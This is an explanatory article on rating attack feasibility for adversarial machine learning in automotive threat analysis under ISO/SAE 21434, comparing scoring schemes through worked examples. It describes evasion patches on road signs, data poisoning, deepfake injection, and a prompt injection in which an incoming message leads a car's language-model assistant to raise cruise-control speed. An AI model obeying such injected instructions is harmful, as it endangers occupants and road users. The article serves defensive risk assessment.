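# Rating attack feasibility for adversarial machine learning in combined safety and security risk assessment

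## What attack feasibility is and why it is rated

Attack feasibility is a rating of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a product. The road-vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, uses a scale from very low to high. Analysts combine this rating with a rating of how much harm the attack would do, and use the result to decide which risks to treat and how.

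Cars, medical devices and industrial machines increasingly contain machine learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) defines adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks on learning algorithms and of defences against them. The attacks work through a model's inputs, training data or parameters, and they can succeed even if the product has no ordinary software bug.

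### One altered road sign

A car's cruise control might adopt whatever limit a model detects on speed-limit signs in the forward camera's images. If somebody puts a few strips of tape on a 30 km/h sign outside a school and the model outputs 80 km/h, the car speeds up.

The harm here is injury to a child crossing the road, and severity is how bad that injury would be. ISO/SAE 21434 calls its rating of harm the impact rating. Safety engineers call the condition that can lead to harm the hazard, which here is a car driving at 80 where 30 is safe. The hazard is the same whether tape, mud or a broken sensor caused it.

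*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) defines a damage scenario as the bad consequence that follows when someone compromises an asset, and a threat scenario as a statement of the actions that could lead to it. "Someone alters a speed limit sign so that the car adopts a false limit" is a threat scenario. An attack path gives the concrete steps, such as buying a camera similar to the car's, finding a pattern of tape that fools it, driving to the sign and applying the tape unseen. Feasibility is rated for each attack path, so one threat scenario can have several paths with different ratings. Risk combines feasibility with the severity of the damage.

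### Feasibility in place of frequency

Engineers can estimate how many sensors will fail across a fleet of cars. Suppose an image sensor fails about once in 100 million hours of operation. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours, so the engineer expects about three sensor failures a year, at no particular place or time. The estimate works because sensors fail for physical reasons unrelated to who is crossing the road. It also helps with design, since two sensors that fail independently will almost never fail in the same hour.

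None of this applies to the tape. The attacker picks the school and the hour when classes end, and a second camera running the same model will probably misread the same sign. Ten years without an attack prove little, because one video with instructions could make such attacks common within a weekend. The contrast is sharper with machine learning, because a model that misreads one image in a million has an excellent error rate, but the attacker works only to find that image and put it in front of the camera. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary software, which has many kinds of bugs, of which only those that attackers exploit matter for security.

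The EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes a similar distinction. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read Article 15 as two separate duties: paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, such as mud on the sign, and paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to alter a system's behaviour, such as putting tape on it.

The probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, so an analyst who raises the probability of an attack has to lower the probability that nothing happens. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) uses possibility theory instead, where the only such constraint is that the most possible outcome gets the value one. The absence of an attack always scores one, since attackers can always choose not to attack, and an attack can score 0.9 beside it without contradiction.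 ISO/SAE 21434 does not use this mathematics, but its ratings behave in much the same way, in that a "high" rating for the taped sign does not measure how many signs people will tape.

Sources do not use these terms consistently. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) calls the feasibility rating of an attack path its "likelihood". CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, adopts the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An analyst who enters a feasibility rating in a form's probability field therefore assumes that easier attacks happen more often. This assumption is plausible on average but weak for any single attack.

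### What the rating leaves out

The largest omission from attack feasibility ratings is the attacker's motive. The best-known method adds up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment, none of which covers why someone would attack.

Analysts consider motive earlier, when they identify threats. EVITA, a research project on securing vehicle networks, drew up a list of attackers' goals for this purpose, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce. The list includes insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker, turning all the traffic lights green and mass terrorism. Dantas and colleagues suggest writing down what sort of attacker the team has in mind, such as a bored teenager or a state agency, because different attackers lead to different threat scenarios. Analysts then use the five factors to rate how much effort each scenario takes, without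 considering the attacker's reward.

Other methods include the attacker in the calculation. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2019) uses three scores between 1 and 4 to calculate a probability for each pairing of an actor with an attack scenario. *MAGIC* (2022) estimates how likely cyber incidents are at an organisation. It starts from how attractive the organisation is as a target, because attractive targets draw more capable attackers, who succeed more often.

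An analyst can reasonably leave motive out of a car's attack feasibility rating. The car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and nobody can forecast who will hold a grudge against its maker or driver over that time. The analyst can at least look up or test the skill and equipment an attack requires. The drawback is that two equally easy attacks get the same rating even if one would earn the attacker a lot of money and the other nothing. That seems acceptable where an attack could kill someone, because the resulting error is on the side of caution.

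A second omission is whether anyone would notice the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares a stealthy attack on a lane-keeping system with four others, including a replay of old messages and a plain denial of service. All five have severe impact and high feasibility, so they all receive the maximum risk value of 5. The paper then adds a factor to the risk formula for whether an attack escapes detection. Detection matters a good deal for the taped sign, because a driver who sees the car accelerate past a school can brake, but one looking at a phone may not.

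### The attacks

An evasion attack changes the input a model receives while the product is in use. The attacker usually does this with an adversarial example, which CEN and CENELEC define as an input with a small perturbation that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. In the laboratory, the perturbation may change pixel values too slightly for a person to see. Tape on a sign is visible, but a passer-by will probably take it for vandalism.

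How the attacker finds a working pattern depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals (its architecture and learned parameters). Because a model is a long chain of arithmetic, the attacker can compute, pixel by pixel, which changes push the answer from 30 towards 80. A black-box attack doesn't use the internals, and there are two common ways to carry one out.

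In one of these, the query-only attack, the attacker shows the target many chosen inputs, records the answers and keeps the changes that help. For the sign reader, this could mean buying the same camera unit from a scrapyard and holding a screen in front of it for a week. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) includes such a person among its attacker profiles, an analyst with a "donor unit" from the parts market and no time limit.

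The other way relies on transferability, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model that also reads road signs, develops a white-box attack on it, and then tries that attack on the real car. The attacker may have no contact with the car before the day of the attack.

Plain-language attacks target products that contain a large language model, such as a voice assistant that can change vehicle settings. The attacker writes or speaks instructions that make the model act against its intended use. CEN and CENELEC distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker gives the instructions to the system directly, from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in a document or web page that the system processes later. Neither requires calculating pixel values, so the skill involved is hard to compare with that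 of the other attacks.

Poisoning happens before the product ships or before its next update. An attacker adds altered examples to the training data, such as pictures of 30 speed limit signs that have a small yellow sticker and are labelled 80, and the finished model misreads any sign with the sticker. The attacker can also tamper with a pre-trained model that the manufacturer builds on, which CEN and CENELEC treat separately as model poisoning. Their draft also covers confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. These matter for safety mostly as a first step, because an attacker who has copied a model can then attack it as a white box.

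Shapira and colleagues argue that conventional cybersecurity frameworks do not cover weaknesses specific to learned models. They also argue that the software libraries researchers use to attack models measure how well a model resists attack, but not whether a real attacker could gain access to the deployed system. Their method rates each system for one chosen threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, whose access and knowledge affect the scores.

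### The steps of a TARA

The ratings come from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Before it begins, the team defines the functions, preliminary architecture and boundary of the item under assessment, along with the assumptions about its surroundings. The road sign lies outside the sign reader's boundary, but the light it reflects is an input, so the team has to treat that light as a route for attack. Breier and Hou list seven activities that come after this definition, illustrated here with the road sign.

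1. In asset identification, the team lists what deserves protection and which property matters, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. The output is a list of assets and damage scenarios. Here the asset is the speed limit that the model reports, the property is its integrity, and the damage scenario is a collision at excessive speed.
2. Threat scenario identification produces statements of what someone could do to cause each damage scenario. Altering a sign is one, and sending a forged limit over the car's internal network is another.
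3. In the impact rating, the team rates each damage scenario for its safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences, on four levels from negligible to severe. The safety level comes from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles.
4. Attack path analysis breaks each threat scenario into sequences of steps. Teams work downwards from the attacker's goal with an attack tree, or upwards from known weaknesses.
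5. The attack feasibility rating gives each path one of the four levels: high, medium, low or very low.
6. Risk value determination turns impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1 to 5, for example with a matrix.
7. In the risk treatment decision, the organisation avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it or retains it. If it shares the risk, or retains it on the strength of an assumption, it records the reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor afterwards.

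The impact rating can depend on small differences in the damage scenario. Using the standard's example of a headlamp system, Dantas and colleagues rate the sudden loss of light during a night drive as major for safety, but a light that will not switch on as only moderate. The system also includes a camera that dips the beam for oncoming traffic, yet both threat scenarios they use to illustrate the second step are attacks over the car's internal network. A team used to thinking about network messages could easily overlook attacks that change what the camera sees.

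Overlooking a path can make a threat scenario's rating too low, because the standard suggests giving the scenario the highest feasibility rating of any path that leads to it. Suppose stealing the sign reader's parameters from the manufacturer rates very low, experimenting on a scrapyard camera rates medium, and printing a ready-made pattern from the internet rates high. The scenario then rates high, and adding ten harder paths would not change that. Overlooking the printed pattern would lower the rating to medium.

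Breier and Hou note that the standard prescribes no method for determining the level in step five. It gives three example approaches in an annex and leaves the choice to the organisation.

### Who requires the assessment

The vehicle cybersecurity rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), require authorities to refuse approval of a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not performed an "exhaustive risk assessment". Manufacturers must also have processes that keep the assessment current. The regulation is in force, and its third supplement took effect on 10 January 2025. It makes allowances for designs that predate the rules, but only for cars, goods vehicles and trailers first approved before 1 July 2024, and for motorcycles and similar vehicles first approved before 1 July 2029. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist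 deliberate manipulation, but it does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Road vehicles are listed in a separate part of the act's annex, and the high-risk requirements apply to them only through the sector's own legislation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to that part too. The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to explain how to satisfy Article 15(5), but it carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, gives 15 May to 15 July 2026 as the period for public comment, and the project stages listed for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) put a formal vote after that.

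The UN regulation's annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Its first 28 entries include forged messages, stolen cryptographic keys, leftover debug ports and interference with sensors, but no attacks on learned models. Manufacturers still cannot ignore the taped sign, because UNECE also requires them to consider "any other relevant risk".

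## How attack-potential points are assigned and added

Adding up points for an attack comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators work from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), a manual with the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). They search public sources for possible weaknesses and try to exploit them. For each weakness, they report the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, with points for each. The total, called the attack potential, determines whether the product passes. At the lowest evaluation level, a product fails if an attacker with less than "Enhanced-Basic" attack potential can exploit a weakness in it. Evaluators report a weakness that takes more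 effort as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

Breier and Hou trace two automotive methods back to ISO/IEC 18045. The EVITA project combined that standard's points with attack trees, and ISO/SAE 21434 later included a version in its annex, alongside two simpler approaches based on the attack vector or CVSS. A smartcard laboratory uses the point total to judge whether a finished product withstands an attacker of a given strength. A TARA team, which often has no finished product yet, reads the total as a feasibility rating, where more points mean lower feasibility.

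### The five factors and their points

These are the example values in ISO/SAE 21434, as Breier and Hou give them:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
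| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |
| **Rating of the total** | below 14: high; from 14: medium; from 20: low; from 25: very low |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and applying it. Analysts estimate it from what experts know at the time of the rating.

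The most useful definitions of expertise are in the smartcard industry's guide, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). A layman has no particular skill. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings a manual describes, while an expert can invent an attack or adapt one to a new target. "Multiple experts" applies only if the attack needs experts from clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

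Knowledge of the target depends on how well the developer protects the information. Anyone can find public information, and partners share restricted information under non-disclosure agreements. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014), a report from a European biometrics project, defines confidential information as available only inside the organisation that develops the system. Its highest level, which corresponds to "strictly confidential", is for information that only certain people or groups in that organisation can see.

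The window of opportunity is unlimited for a car's owner, or for someone with a spare unit in a laboratory. The next level, easy, covers access that is readily available but limited in time. Breier and Hou rate the window moderate for a workshop that has the car for hours or days, and difficult for an intruder who has minutes or hours. A laptop counts as standard equipment. Specialised equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, is fairly expensive or hard to buy. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, custom-made or under controlled access, and the top level applies when different steps of the attack need different bespoke tools.

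Suppose the attacker who experiments on a sign-reading camera from a scrapyard is an expert (6 points) who needs four weeks (4), a supplier's document under a non-disclosure agreement (3) and a specialised test rig (4), and has unlimited access to the camera (0). The total is 17, which rates attack feasibility as medium. If the work takes five weeks, elapsed time scores 17 instead of 4, the total rises to 30, and the rating drops two levels to very low.

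The correct value for "up to six months" is 17 points, though some secondary sources print 10. Breier and Hou give 17 in their table and again in their text, where they criticise the jump from 4 to 17. With 10 points, the five-week attack would score 23 and rate low.

Elapsed time is the only factor that can raise a total above 13 by itself. The highest scores for the other four are 8, 11, 10 and 9, all inside the high band. An attack that needs strictly confidential design data but is otherwise trivial therefore still gets a high feasibility rating, even if nobody outside the company could realistically obtain the data. The bands also vary in width, with "low" covering only five totals and "very low" covering 33, up to the maximum of 57.

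Attackers can often trade one factor for another. Tekampe and colleagues describe a fake fingerprint that a layman could make given a lot of time, or a proficient attacker could make in a day. If the layman needs two months, the ISO/SAE table gives 17 points for the layman's route (medium feasibility) and 3 for the proficient attacker's (high feasibility). Tekampe and colleagues advise scoring every realistic combination and keeping the smallest total, since attackers choose the easiest route.

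### Scoring discovery and exploitation separately

Many attacks are much harder to invent than to copy, and Tekampe and colleagues consider this an important drawback of a single score. Their example is a "golden fake", a false finger made from one particular material. Finding the material may take extensive research, but the fake then almost always fools the targeted model of scanner within a few tries. A scanner that detects 99 percent of fakes may still have no defence against the golden fake.

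A pattern of tape that fools a sign reader has the same property. Its inventor needed five weeks and scored 30 points. Someone who downloads the pattern needs an hour, no skill, public information, a roll of tape and a short time unobserved at the roadside. This attack scores 1 point, for an easy window of opportunity, so its feasibility is rated high. ISO/SAE 21434 does not distinguish inventing an attack from copying it, so the result depends on which person the analyst has in mind. In Breier and Hou's examples of hardware attacks, the state of public knowledge alone changes the points for elapsed time and expertise by up to 16.

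Smartcard evaluators score each attack twice. The first score, for discovery (called "identification" in the smartcard documents), covers the effort to create the attack and show that it works on the product. Discovery is supposed to produce a script, a step-by-step description that someone else could follow. The second score, for exploitation, covers the effort of a different attacker who uses the script on another copy of the product. Evaluators often estimate this effort instead of carrying out the exploitation. The Joint Interpretation Library calls full sharing of the script a worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

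ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is the European Union's edition of the method. Needing an expert adds 5 points in discovery and 4 in exploitation. Work that takes between an hour and a day adds 1 point in discovery but 3 in exploitation, presumably because it is harder to get that long alone with somebody else's card than in one's own laboratory. Evaluators add the discovery and exploitation scores. A total up to 15 gets no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The EU's certification group endorsed this version in March 2025, but the published text still describes it as a draft awaiting adoption by the European Commission.

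In the smartcard method, exploitation scores zero if the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, because the script already contains the key. A tape pattern that fools every car with the same machine-learning model comes close to this case. Someone copying the attack still has to visit the sign, but all the difficult work went into the pattern. Adding the discovery and exploitation scores can hide how easy an attack is to copy, because a high discovery score raises the total. An analyst who wants to know how widely an attack could spread should look at the exploitation score on its own.

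### Scales made for learned systems

The closest adaptation to machine learning so far is ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft standard for face, voice and other biometric recognition. It deals with attackers who replace the camera's data with their own. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a presentation by the draft's editor, explains that good detection systems easily detect a deepfake shown on a screen in front of the camera. The attacker therefore installs a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real webcam, and feeds the deepfake video straight into it.

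The draft takes its two phases from the smartcard method and has seven factors. In this table, the first number is for discovery and the second for exploitation:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time, in working days | under 1 hour: 0/0; under 1 day: 1/3; under 3 days: 2/4; under 7 days: 3/6; under 25 days: 6/8; over 25 days: 10/10 |
| Expertise | layperson: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; multiple experts: 7/6 |
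| Knowledge of the product | public: 0/0; restricted: 2/2; sensitive: 4/3; critical: 6/5 |
| Equipment | standard: 0/0; specialised: 2/4; bespoke: 4/6; multiple bespoke: 6/10 |
| Access to the product | easy: 0/0; moderate: 2/2; difficult: 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | not needed or easy: 0/0; moderate: 4/4; difficult: 8/8 |
| Scrutiny | none: 0/0; overseen: 2/3 |
| **Level for the total** | 0 to 9: no rating; 10 to 19: Basic; 20 to 29: Enhanced Basic; 30 to 39: Moderate/Substantial; 40 or more: High |

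The last two factors have no counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434. An image of a face is easy to obtain from social networks, while an iris image may require special equipment and the victim's full cooperation. "Overseen" means a trained operator quickly checks the session from a distance. Evaluators can also mark time, equipment or scrutiny as "not practical". Scrutiny might get this mark if a guard stands beside the user and checks thoroughly. A single such mark overrides the total, because one insurmountable obstacle is enough to stop an attack. This fixes the problem with the confidential design data, at least for these three factors.

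At the draft's "Substantial" evaluation level, a laboratory tests the product for 25 person-days and tries at least ten kinds of fake data and two injection methods. The product fails if any attack rated up to Moderate succeeds. If only a High-rated attack succeeds, the product passes and the weakness remains as a residual risk. The laboratory also runs at least 300 legitimate transactions, with a recommended limit of 15 percent for wrong rejections, so that a product cannot pass by rejecting everyone.

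These numbers come from the first working draft, of April 2025, and may change. ISO/IEC lists the project as a working draft whose comment period has closed. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the European Association for Biometrics still expects a weighted score. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The testing laboratory iBeta already offers evaluations against CEN/TS 18099, the draft's European predecessor, which came out in November 2024 and also scores attacks in two phases.

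*Analysis of attacks on AI systems*, a white paper that the French AI association Hub France IA published in January 2026 with the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, uses a much simpler scale meant for AI systems of all kinds. Its "technical ease" indicator is the average of five criteria: time spent, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. Each is scored from 1 to 3, and here a higher number means an easier attack. For time, 1 means weeks to months, 2 means several days to a week, and 3 means a few hours to a day. For access, 1 means that the attacker needs elevated rights such as an administrator's, 2 means an ordinary internal account, and 3 means only the access that the general public has. The average is rounded to a whole number, which gives a rating of low, medium or high ease. In the white paper's example, an attacker corrupts the data from which a public chatbot keeps learning.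 This attack scores 3 on every criterion, so its ease is high.

Averaging has the same weakness as adding, because easy factors can offset a hard one. An attack that only an administrator could carry out, but is otherwise effortless, scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. The average of 2.6 rounds up to 3, the highest ease rating. The working group calls its analysis "purely subjective" and asks readers to adapt the scales to their organisation. The indicator is a published proposal, not a standard, and is better suited to a first sorting of attacks than to a safety decision.

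Work on certifying AI under the Common Criteria itself is at an earlier stage. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) is the abstract of a talk scheduled for the International Common Criteria Conference on 1 October 2026. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product, and the presenters have developed a modular one for machine learning systems in general. They take the AI-specific assets from prEN 18282 and examine them with ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, whereas most existing work concentrates on exploiting the model. The profile is still a conference proposal, and the abstract sets out no new points for learned models, so a TARA team cannot take any ratings from it.

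### One deepfake on three scales

Suppose a car-sharing service checks new customers by comparing a selfie video with their driving licence. A banned driver wants to use a deepfake and a virtual camera to open an account in someone else's name. An expert spends four working days getting the method to work, after which a proficient attacker can repeat it in half a day. These levels are illustrative assumptions.

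| Factor | Assumption | Draft ISO/IEC 25456: discovery | Draft ISO/IEC 25456: exploitation | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 days, then half a day | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | expert, then proficient | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Knowledge | public information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | laptop and free software | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access or window of opportunity | public app, unlimited tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
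| Victim's biometric data | photos from social networks | 0 | 0 | no such factor |
| Scrutiny | fully automatic check | 0 | 0 | no such factor |
| **Total** | | **8** | **5** | **7** |

The draft's total of 13 points falls in the Basic range. The same total would get no rating on the smartcard scale, so a total can only be interpreted on the scale it was calculated for. On the ISO/SAE table the attack scores 7, which means its feasibility is high. This agrees with the Basic rating, which means that a fairly weak attacker is enough. If the ISO/SAE analyst rates only the person who repeats the attack, the total falls to 3 and the feasibility rating stays high.

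Hub France IA's indicator rates the copier's work as easier than the expert's. The expert's work scores 2 for time, 3 for resources, 1 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 3 for access, which averages 2.4, or medium ease. The copier's scores 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 on the same factors, which averages 2.8, or high ease.

Now suppose the service has an operator watch every session remotely, and the attacker has to meet the victim to record usable video. In the draft, the operator adds 5 points over the two phases and the meeting adds 8, which brings the total to 26 and raises the attack to Enhanced Basic. The ISO/SAE table has no row for either obstacle, so the analyst has to account for both under window of opportunity. Rating the window moderate gives a total of 11 points and keeps feasibility high, while rating it difficult gives 17 and lowers feasibility to medium.

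## Choosing among the three ISO/SAE 21434 approaches

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three ways to rate attack feasibility. One adds up points. The attack-vector approach depends only on how close the attacker has to get, and the approach based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds three more properties of the attack. All three use the same four ratings, from very low to high, but the choice of approach can change the rating for an attack on a camera or a microphone.

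### Attack vector

In the attack-vector approach, feasibility is high for a network attack, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. TTVMA's *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2026), from Taiwan's vehicle industry association, applies this to a forged control message that switches off a car's headlamps. Access over the cellular connection counts as network and rates high, Bluetooth counts as adjacent and rates medium, and plugging into the diagnostic port counts as local and rates low.

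The last of these already takes some interpretation. The attacker has to be in the car to reach the diagnostic port, so another analyst could classify the attack vector as physical and rate the same path very low. The guideline's choice makes sense if "physical" means tampering with the hardware, because this attacker only sends messages through a port designed to receive them.

### The exploitability formula

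CVSS is mainly a method for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities, but Annex G uses only the four metrics that describe how easily someone can exploit one. These are their weights in version 3.1:

| Metric | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (V) | how close the attacker has to get | network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (C) | whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
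| Privileges required (P) | what rights on the system the attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (U) | whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something | none 0.85; required 0.62 |

The weights for P are those for an attack that stays within the vulnerable component. The analyst multiplies the four weights to get the exploitability value:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

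Bergler (2023) reproduces the annex's thresholds. A value from 0.12 to 1.05 means very low feasibility, 1.06 to 1.99 low, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, and 2.96 to 3.89 high.

These thresholds divide the range of possible values into four nearly equal parts, which makes "high" hard to reach. Of the 48 combinations of levels in the table, only a network attack with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction rates high, at 3.89. If a driver has to open a message first, E drops to 2.84 and the rating to medium. An adjacent attack can't exceed 2.84 either, so no attack over Bluetooth rates high. A local attack reaches 2.52 at most, which is medium, but the attack-vector approach rates every local attack low, so the two quick approaches can give different ratings for the same vector.

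Annex G leaves out the CVSS metrics for harm because a TARA rates impact separately. *ACTISM* (2024), a method for modelling the security of a vehicle as threats change, uses CVSS in its feasibility step and lists the impact metrics there too. An analyst who takes a combined CVSS score from a tool, enters it as the feasibility rating and then multiplies it by impact counts the harm twice. *ACTISM* also uses version 3.1 rather than the newer 4.0, on the grounds that tools and industry standards support 3.1 more widely.

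### The cap on physical attacks

Breier and Hou's main criticism of the two quick approaches is that neither can give a physical attack anything but the lowest rating. For the attack-vector approach this is plain from the list of ratings. For CVSS, Breier and Hou set the other three metrics to the values most favourable to the attacker:

E ≤ 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

The upper limit for "very low" is 1.05, so every attack with a physical vector gets that rating. A more typical hardware attack, with high complexity, scores 0.52. Extracting a fleet-wide key through an unprotected debug port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from an independently evaluated security chip.

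Breier and Hou also looked at ten published attacks on automotive components, all of them successful and all with a step that needed physical access. In one, researchers read master keys out of a control unit with standard programming tools. After that, intercepting a single radio signal was enough to clone a remote control for somebody else's car. The attack-vector and CVSS-based approaches rate all ten paths very low. (The ten were chosen because they worked, so they can show that the rating misses real attacks, but not how often.)

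With the standard's example risk matrix, very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2 if the impact is severe and 1 if it is moderate or major. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce only risks with a value of 3 or higher. At such an organisation, no physical attack would lead to a security requirement.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the rating models' background in office IT. An intruder trying to reach a company's server room faces locks and witnesses, whereas someone who wants to reprogram an engine controller usually owns the car or has the owner's consent, and can take as long as they like. Most attacks on engine electronics are of this second kind, and remote attacks on the controller are difficult if it cannot receive updates over the air.

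Oberti and colleagues adjust the attack-vector ratings with data from Twitter. Their software searches for hashtags such as "#chiptuning", calculates an index from the views and interactions of matching posts, and raises or lowers the ratings accordingly. When they used only recent posts, the ranking for engine reprogramming changed again, because tuners had moved from opening the unit to using the diagnostic port. The index corrects the rating for a popular attack, but popularity doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. Nobody posts about putting a printed patch on a speed limit sign, so the index couldn't show how hard that is.

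### A printed patch on a road sign

Suppose an attacker uses public software to design a patch that makes a car's sign recognition system misread 30 as 80. The attacker tests the patch on a freely available surrogate model, prints it and sticks it on the sign at night.

For the attack-potential approach, we assume that the attack takes up to a week (1 point) and requires a proficient attacker (3), public information (0) and standard equipment (0). Access is moderate (4) because the attacker must work on a public road without attracting attention. The total is 8, well inside the high band. An analyst who rates access as difficult gets 14, which is medium. Any other access level keeps the rating at high.

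With CVSS, the analyst must first choose an attack vector. For an attack with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, a physical vector gives an E of 0.91 and very low feasibility. If the analyst instead treats the camera's optical channel as adjacent access, E is 2.84 and feasibility is medium. The attack-vector approach gives the same rating for each vector.

The other metrics matter less here, though they are not much clearer. Driving past with cruise control on could count as user interaction, which would lower the adjacent value to 2.07, still medium. An analyst who assumes no user interaction but sets complexity to high, because the attacker can't control rain, glare or viewing angle, gets 1.62, which is low. Three careful analysts could therefore apply the same formula to the same patch and arrive at very low, low and medium.

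### Why light and sound have no vector

ISO/SAE 21434 does not define the attack vectors itself. As TTVMA restates the clause, analysts are to rate the main attack vector of the path using the CVSS definitions, which are about computers. In Google Cloud's wording, a physical attack requires the attacker to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable component". Here the vulnerable component is the camera or the model behind it, but the attacker touches only a sign that belongs to the local council.

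Adjacent doesn't fit either. It assumes that the component is connected to a network stack (the software that handles network protocols) and that the attacker is limited to a neighbouring part of the network, but light from a road sign doesn't use a network protocol. Local doesn't fit because the attacker would have to be able to read, write or execute something on the system, and this attacker can't.

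Analysts therefore have to argue by analogy. They can rate the attack as physical because somebody must go to a particular place and alter an object there, or as adjacent because it works at short range without contact with the car, much as Bluetooth does. Adjacent seems better for safety purposes. A physical attack gets its low weight partly because the attacker has to visit each target, whereas one visit to the sign affects every passing car that uses the same model. But that is a judgement about consequences, and the definitions don't require it.

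Attacks through sound raise the same difficulty. A voice assistant might receive an instruction from a person standing at the window, a passenger's phone, or an advertisement on the car radio, and the microphone picks up much the same signal each time. The advertisement can reach thousands of cars, while the person at the window can reach only one, but a broadcast is still not a network connection to the assistant.

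Breier and Hou leave the matter open too. They list sensor spoofing among the attacks that need "their own feasibility interpretation" and limit their method to attacks on control-unit hardware. A team can settle the matter internally, because the standard permits an organisation to use its own feasibility scale if it maps the results to the standard's four ratings. The team should write its rule down before rating anything, so that nobody picks the attack vector to get a preferred rating.

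### An instruction sent over a network

Suppose the car's assistant uses a large language model to read out incoming messages and can also change vehicle settings. An attacker sends a message with an instruction to raise the cruise control speed, worded so that the model follows it.

The message arrives over a network, so the attack vector is clear and the attack-vector approach rates feasibility high. In the CVSS-based approach, E is 3.89 (high feasibility) if the assistant processes messages as soon as they arrive, and 2.84 (medium) if the driver has to ask for the message. In the attack-potential approach, up to a week of experimenting (1) by a proficient attacker (3) with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access (0 each) is assumed. The total is 4, so feasibility is high. TTVMA gives remote attacks through a mobile phone interface, without preconditions, as an example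 of unlimited access.

| Approach | Patch, vector taken as physical | Patch, vector taken as adjacent | Message over a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | very low | medium | high |
| CVSS-based | 0.91: very low | 2.84: medium | 3.89: high (2.84: medium, if the driver has to ask for it) |
| Attack potential | 8: high | 8: high | 4: high |

The patch and the message are about equally feasible under the attack potential approach. Under the quick approaches, they are three levels apart if the patch is rated as a physical vector, even though both attackers need a week, moderate skill and a laptop. If both attacks could kill someone, the standard's example matrix gives the message a risk value of 5 and the patch 2. A team with a treatment threshold of 3 would spend its budget on the assistant and do nothing about the sign reader.

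Distance matters because a remote attacker can try the attack on many cars without going near them, so the message's rating may still be right. But the attack-vector approach is based only on distance, and CVSS weights distance so heavily that the other three metrics together cannot offset it.

### Evidence that the approaches disagree

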